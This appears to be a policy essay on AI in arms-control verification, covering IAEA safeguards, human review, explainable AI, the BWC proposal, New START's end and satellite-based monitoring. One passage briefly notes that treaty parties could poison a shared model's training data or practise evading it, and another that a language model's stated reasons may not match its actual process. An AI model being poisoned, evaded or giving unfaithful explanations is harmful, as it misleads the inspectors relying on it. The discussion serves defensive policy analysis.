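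The agency did not publish the number of people who answered. If it rounded the four percentages in the usual way, at least 36 people must have answered, because no smaller group could produce all four figures. The poll shows that participants had hopes for AI, but it gives little evidence of whether they would rely on its output. In the workshop's discussion, participants were more cautious and expected that inspectors would need time to trust algorithms, however well the algorithms worked.

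### Keeping a human in the loop

The most common remedy is to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person reviews the system's output and makes the judgement. The IAEA took this position after its 2025 workshop, saying that AI cannot replace inspectors and analysts or recommend safeguards conclusions, and that people must validate its output. Human review also gives an accused state someone to question. An inspector can present the evidence, respond to objections and withdraw a mistaken finding.

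But people tend to defer to machines, especially when they are short of time or the machine is usually right. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) gives two military examples. In 2003 the US Patriot air defence system shot down several friendly aircraft although human operators were in the loop. Operators of Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying targets, reportedly did not have enough time to verify its recommendations. Inspectors usually have days or weeks instead of seconds, so they are in a better position to disagree with a machine, provided they have enough staff to use that time.

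Frequent false alarms can have the opposite effect. In the illustration, a reviewer would see about 21 false alarms for every true one and might begin to dismiss them all. A person who reviews only the alarms never sees what the model missed. Inspectors could find some of these cases by also examining a random sample of unflagged sites.

Analysts who see the model's conclusion first may look for reasons to agree with it. Parada and colleagues suggest running AI in parallel with expert analysis, as an alternative assessment. The analysts could record their own judgement before seeing the model's, and a colleague could examine the cases where the two differ. This would keep much of the independence that makes a second check valuable, but it would save less labour. An inspectorate could reserve this procedure for findings that might lead to an accusation and let the software sort routine footage.

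### Explaining the output

Explainable AI methods are meant to show which features of the data led a model to its output. One simple method is to cover part of an image and run the model again. Suppose the model gives a 90 percent probability that a picture shows a missile launcher. If covering the vehicle lowers the figure to 20 percent, the model was probably responding to the vehicle. If the figure falls only when the snow around the vehicle is covered, the model may have learned to associate snow with launchers. An analyst could then reject the result, and the developers could correct the training data.

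This is useful for finding mistakes, but it doesn't prove that an alarm is right. The test shows which part of the image affected the model's output, but not why the model classified that shape as a launcher or whether it is one. Different explanation methods can also highlight different parts of the same image. A language model can give fluent reasons for its answer, but they may not match the process that produced it. Someone would have to test the explanations as well as the model.

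The Friedensgutachten chapter makes trust in the tools a condition for using AI in verification, and notes that explainable AI exists for only a few areas. The IAEA's 2025 workshop concluded that where people cannot fully explain a system's decisions, they must rigorously validate the system and its outputs. The best explanation for an accused state may not involve the model. If the software leads inspectors to a building and their samples contain enriched uranium, they can base their case on the samples.

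### Building or inspecting a model together

The parties to a treaty might trust a model more if they built it together, or if each could inspect it. They could agree on the training data, the alert threshold and a set of test cases, and then use a cryptographic code, as in the "glass box" proposal, to check before each use that nobody had changed the finished software. This would address the suspicion that another government had secretly altered the model, but it would not make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

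Joint development has risks of its own. A party could contribute misleading training pictures that teach the model to overlook a certain kind of shelter. A state that receives a full copy of the model for inspection can also use it to practise evasion. A neutral body could limit both dangers by keeping some test cases secret and letting governments examine the software only on its premises, but the parties would first have to agree on a body they all considered neutral.

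Alternatively, each side could build its own model and run it on the same images. If both models flagged the same site, the accused state would find it harder to blame the other side's software. If they disagreed, the inspectors would know where to look more closely. The benefit would again depend on the models being independent, since models trained on the same commercial satellite pictures might make the same errors.

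In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" for the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification regime. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI cannot create a regime that the members have not agreed to, but could strengthen trust by improving how they collect, compare and interpret information. If one government led the system, it would still have to satisfy the other members about the system's data and tests.

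The Friedensgutachten chapter asks Germany to promote international acceptance of AI in verification and suggests a workshop to begin systematically studying the opportunities and difficulties. For biological weapons, it recommends that Germany examine possible uses of AI and contribute practical exercises. In such an exercise, states could give the same model a set of cases with known answers, some designed to deceive it, and see for themselves how often it was wrong.

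## Can better technology make up for missing trust between states?

In *Emerging Disruptive Technologies*, Schörnig and Sauer conclude that new technologies can significantly improve arms control but are unlikely to compensate for a lack of trust between the states involved. Their training unit, part of an online course by the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (EUNPDC), cites Schörnig's 2022 chapter for examples such as seismic monitoring but gives no source for this conclusion.

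The claim, taken literally, is hard to reconcile with history. States that fully trusted each other would have no reason to verify anything, and the United States and the Soviet Union concluded their main missile treaties as adversaries. An earlier paper by Schörnig clarifies what kind of trust they needed.

### A tight rope

Schörnig wrote *Weapons Verification with High-Tech?* for *Science Peace Security ’19*, the conference proceedings edited by Reuter, Altmann and colleagues (2019). He argues that arms control can fail even when every party wants it, because each fears that another will cheat while it complies. Verification reduces this fear, but inspectors who see enough to reassure their own government may also see military secrets, so verification has to walk "a tight rope" between too little information and too much.

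A calculation with invented numbers shows how far better technology could help. Suppose a treaty is worth 10 points to a government if the other side complies. The government loses 50 points if the other side cheats undetected, and 5 if it discovers the cheating in time to respond. It will sign only if it thinks the risk of cheating is low enough:

| Monitoring | Highest risk of cheating the government can accept |
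|---|---|
| Detects half of all cheating | 27% |
| Detects 90% | 51% |
| Detects 90%, but reveals secrets worth 6 points | 21% |
| Detects everything | 67% |

Better monitoring lets a more suspicious government sign an arms control agreement, so technology can replace some trust. It can't replace all trust, because even a government that detects every violation still has to bear the burden of responding. Monitoring that reveals too many secrets is also worse than weak monitoring.

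AI looks attractive for verification because it can get more out of data that inspectors already have. Yet Schörnig found states reluctant to accept new technology. His example is the Open Skies Treaty, which allows its members to fly over one another's territory with specially certified observation planes. For years the cameras had to be analogue. No member certified and installed digital equipment on one of its planes until Russia did so in 2014. Schörnig attributes the delay to a fear of not being able to cope with everything the new technology could do.

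Software raises the same fear, since a program that counts missiles might also record things the treaty doesn't cover. The program itself would have to be transparent before governments could use it for verification. They could demand explainable algorithms, but Schörnig sees a paradox in this, because the same methods could make machine learning acceptable in autonomous weapons, which many people now consider too unpredictable to use. That is a weak reason not to demand them, since armed forces have their own motives for developing such methods.

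Schörnig ends the paper by warning that politicians who lack the will for arms control should not be able to hide behind "technological excuses for inaction". He also cites Harald Müller's view that relations between states determine what they can agree on. Opponents may accept limits on their weapons, while states on mostly cooperative terms accept far-reaching transparency. On this view, different degrees of trust allow different kinds of agreement.

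### What software cannot supply

Verification needs the monitored state's consent, access to places or data, and an agreed way to judge the findings. Software provides none of these. For example, a better model can get more information from a picture of a building's roof, but it can't show what is inside.

It is easy to overlook that states must agree on how to judge the evidence. SIPRI pointed out in the 1980s that a satellite photograph or seismic pattern can at best help identify suspicious activity. Deciding whether that activity is a violation is far more subjective and depends on the political atmosphere.

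Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are still at this stage. At their talks in August 2025, they had not settled what counts as compliance or how confident they needed to be in it, according to the reporting service CBW Events. They largely agreed that verification should begin with national declarations to an international body, but they did not agree on what should follow. Some delegations objected to using open sources, which AI is best suited to search.

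### The end of New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the strategic nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia could deploy. Its inspections and data exchanges lapsed well before it expired in February 2026. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States responded with countermeasures. President Putin complained that Washington wanted to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia while trying to get into Russian nuclear facilities.

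The treaty expired with no successor in sight, but not because of a technical failure. Satellites had improved throughout its life, and the United States could still see a good deal without Russian help. Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, cite a January 2025 assessment in which the American government concluded with high confidence that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits.

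New arms control agreements with independent verification became rarer after the 1990s. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) examined 128 agreements concluded between 1817 and 2021 and counted 17 new ones with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START. Sensors and computers improved greatly over the same decades, so a lack of technology can't explain the drop. The count is a crude measure, though, because by 2000 states already had treaties on many of the most dangerous weapons.

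Wan and colleagues conclude that verification requires "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability". But they also observe that the most durable regimes arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way of finding out about it. This second explanation, which is about need more than trust, fits the Cold War better. It also implies that better technology may reduce the pressure to agree on inspections, because governments with excellent satellites have another way of finding out about cheating.

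### An AI system for the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention has never had an inspection regime. In 2001 the United States refused to support a verification proposal that had taken years to negotiate, so President Trump's promise of an AI verification system in September 2025 came as a surprise. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), written by a veteran observer of the convention's meetings, notes that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject. He did not explain what the system would analyse, and his administration published no plan.

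Russia called the proposal "brilliant", according to Fluegel (2025) in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*. Russia gave up nothing by praising it, since the proposal did not yet impose any obligations. Experts were divided about how useful AI would be, but Fluegel found none who thought it could close the gap in the convention by itself. Some doubt that true verification is possible, because the same equipment can produce a medicine or a weapon. Using AI to identify every piece of equipment in a laboratory would still not reveal what the staff intended to do with it.

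Lentzos's *Statement on Biological Weapons* (2025), which Emma Ohlson of Pace University read to a UN committee, called the new attention to verification, including AI-based approaches, an opportunity to modernise the convention and a responsibility to do so in a way that reinforces confidence. Fluegel advised diplomats to treat Trump's speech as a political signal and to look for uses of AI that might hold his interest. For instance, American software could help poorer countries with biomedical science and with the voluntary reports that members submit each year.

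According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, 113 members submitted one of those reports in 2025, but 74 restricted access to theirs. A system that used only the public reports would have 39 to work with, and would examine the most open states most closely. The Review suggests a voluntary one-year pilot, limited to off-site analysis and based mainly on open sources. If the software flagged a state, that state would receive the reasons and have time to reply in writing. This would be fairer than an unexplained accusation, but members would first have to agree to the procedure.

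The United States gave more detail at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), the official flyer, announced a discussion of how AI could help combat biological weapons, beginning with the question "What exactly is AI?" Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno listed possible uses such as preparing the annual reports, flagging problematic research and screening orders for synthetic DNA. He turned to verification in his final paragraph but did not link it to AI. The Trench reports that the speakers sidestepped questions about how to prepare AI for verification and maintain confidence in it. That day, Russia blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting, which ended after one day instead of three.

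CBW Events reported in *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) that a working group on strengthening the convention had also just missed its deadline. The working group's draft report included the idea of a new group to develop verification measures. Verification itself would cost far more than this new group, which officials estimated would cost about 600,000 dollars a year for 20 days of meetings, roughly 30 percent of the convention's annual budget.

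By September 2026 the members still had no final report and only five days of negotiation left, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). They had made progress on a mechanism for reviewing scientific developments, and the next review conference was due in 2027. No design for the American system appears to have followed the event in Geneva. Nobody built anything, so the episode does not show what AI could detect. The proposal stalled before governments had discussed who would run the system and which data they would give it.

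### Inspections without inspectors

Igor Morić of Princeton University and Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists accept that Russia is unlikely to readmit inspectors soon, and they propose to verify limits on nuclear weapons without them. There is a good precedent for this. In the 1960s President Johnson offered to place "maximum reliance" on national technical means, and the Arms Control Association thinks this was probably a key to the Soviet Union agreeing to begin strategic arms talks in 1969. For the next ten years, the two sides negotiated without on-site inspection, relying on satellites to make up for the access that Moscow would not grant. They then observed the second agreement, SALT II, until 1986, although the US Senate never ratified it.

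Morić and Korda want to keep New START's limits, resume the data exchanges and add what they call "cooperative technical means". Under the older arrangements, each side promised not to obstruct the other's satellites, but under this proposal each side would also help the other's satellites observe its missiles. One government would choose a missile silo and a time window, and the other would open the silo door while a satellite passed overhead. Covers could hide any parts inside that were irrelevant to the treaty.

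Secretly building more silos would be difficult. Digging a single American Minuteman silo produced about 1,100 cubic metres of earth, and in 2021 independent analysts discovered hundreds of new silos in northern China within two months. AI would help monitor things that move, such as bombers. It could identify and count them in satellite radar images, which can be taken at night and through cloud, and detect which aircraft had moved since the satellite's last pass.

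The satellites would leave some questions open. In a commercial image of a submarine with its hatches open, Morić and Korda could not tell whether five bumps were missile canisters or protective water seals. Military satellites produce much sharper pictures. But even if a state uncovered the top of a missile, a satellite could show how many objects were there but not which were nuclear warheads and which were decoys, so the count would only set an upper limit on the number of warheads. Morić and Korda accept that their scheme would at first detect less than a scheme with inspections would.

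They also take the American assessment of January 2025 as proof that remote monitoring can reveal significant violations without cooperation. This goes too far, because the United States found no large violation, so we can't tell from this case whether it would have noticed one. The discovery of the Chinese silos is better evidence.

The proposal requires no inspectors but still depends on consent. Moscow would have to supply data, open silos on request and answer questions in a joint commission. If it refused, the United States would be left with the monitoring it already has. Morić and Korda consider a refusal to cooperate or clarify a better sign of non-compliance than the results of inspections, which rarely uncover violations directly. But their plan weakens the claim that technology cannot compensate for missing trust, because two governments that want to keep the limits could agree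 to it even if neither would let the other's officers onto its bases.

But satellites would not replace the contact between those officers. Inspections and visits under European agreements on conventional forces bring members of rival armed forces together. AI could help them plan the visits and compare the information governments exchange about troops and equipment. If governments used it to replace the visits, they might have better evidence but less trust. The Arms Control Association's *Deter and Downsize* credits more than 30 years of on-site inspections with making both nuclear powers willing to accept New START's more intrusive checks. Morić and Korda also want inspections to return once relations improve.

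### Can technical work come first?

Perhaps governments could build trust by working on the technology together. Alvira (2025) suggests this in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process* for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose 191 members failed to agree on a final document at their 2015 and 2022 review conferences. Discussion of AI in nuclear command quickly raises national security concerns. At a preparatory meeting in 2025, for example, China objected to the phrase "meaningful human control" because it had no agreed definition.

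Alvira thinks safeguards would be an easier place to start. The IAEA already uses AI for them, its workload is growing while its regular budget stagnates, and all members should want efficient inspections. She recommends an independent group of technical experts and a presentation by the agency at the 2026 review conference. She also notes that scientists from rival countries already cooperate on AI research. Governments that had worked together on safeguards might later find it easier to discuss military uses of AI.

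Alvira anticipates the objection that AI is inherently political, and replies that states can look for common ground on technical questions while acknowledging their differences. But the common ground may be smaller than she hopes. As she acknowledges, many states without nuclear weapons are wary of strengthening non-proliferation while the nuclear powers make little progress on disarmament. More efficient safeguards would mainly mean closer checks on the states without weapons. She also worries that detailed technical debate, for instance about who is responsible when an AI system makes a mistake, could cast doubt on tools the agency is still exploring.

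States have also already consented to safeguards, through agreements that grant the IAEA access. Joint work on safeguards could improve an existing system, but it would not persuade a government to open a missile base or a biological laboratory. Alvira says moving to more sensitive subjects depends on whether "the political will develops in the future". If it does, governments that have already tested a model together will have fewer technical questions to settle.
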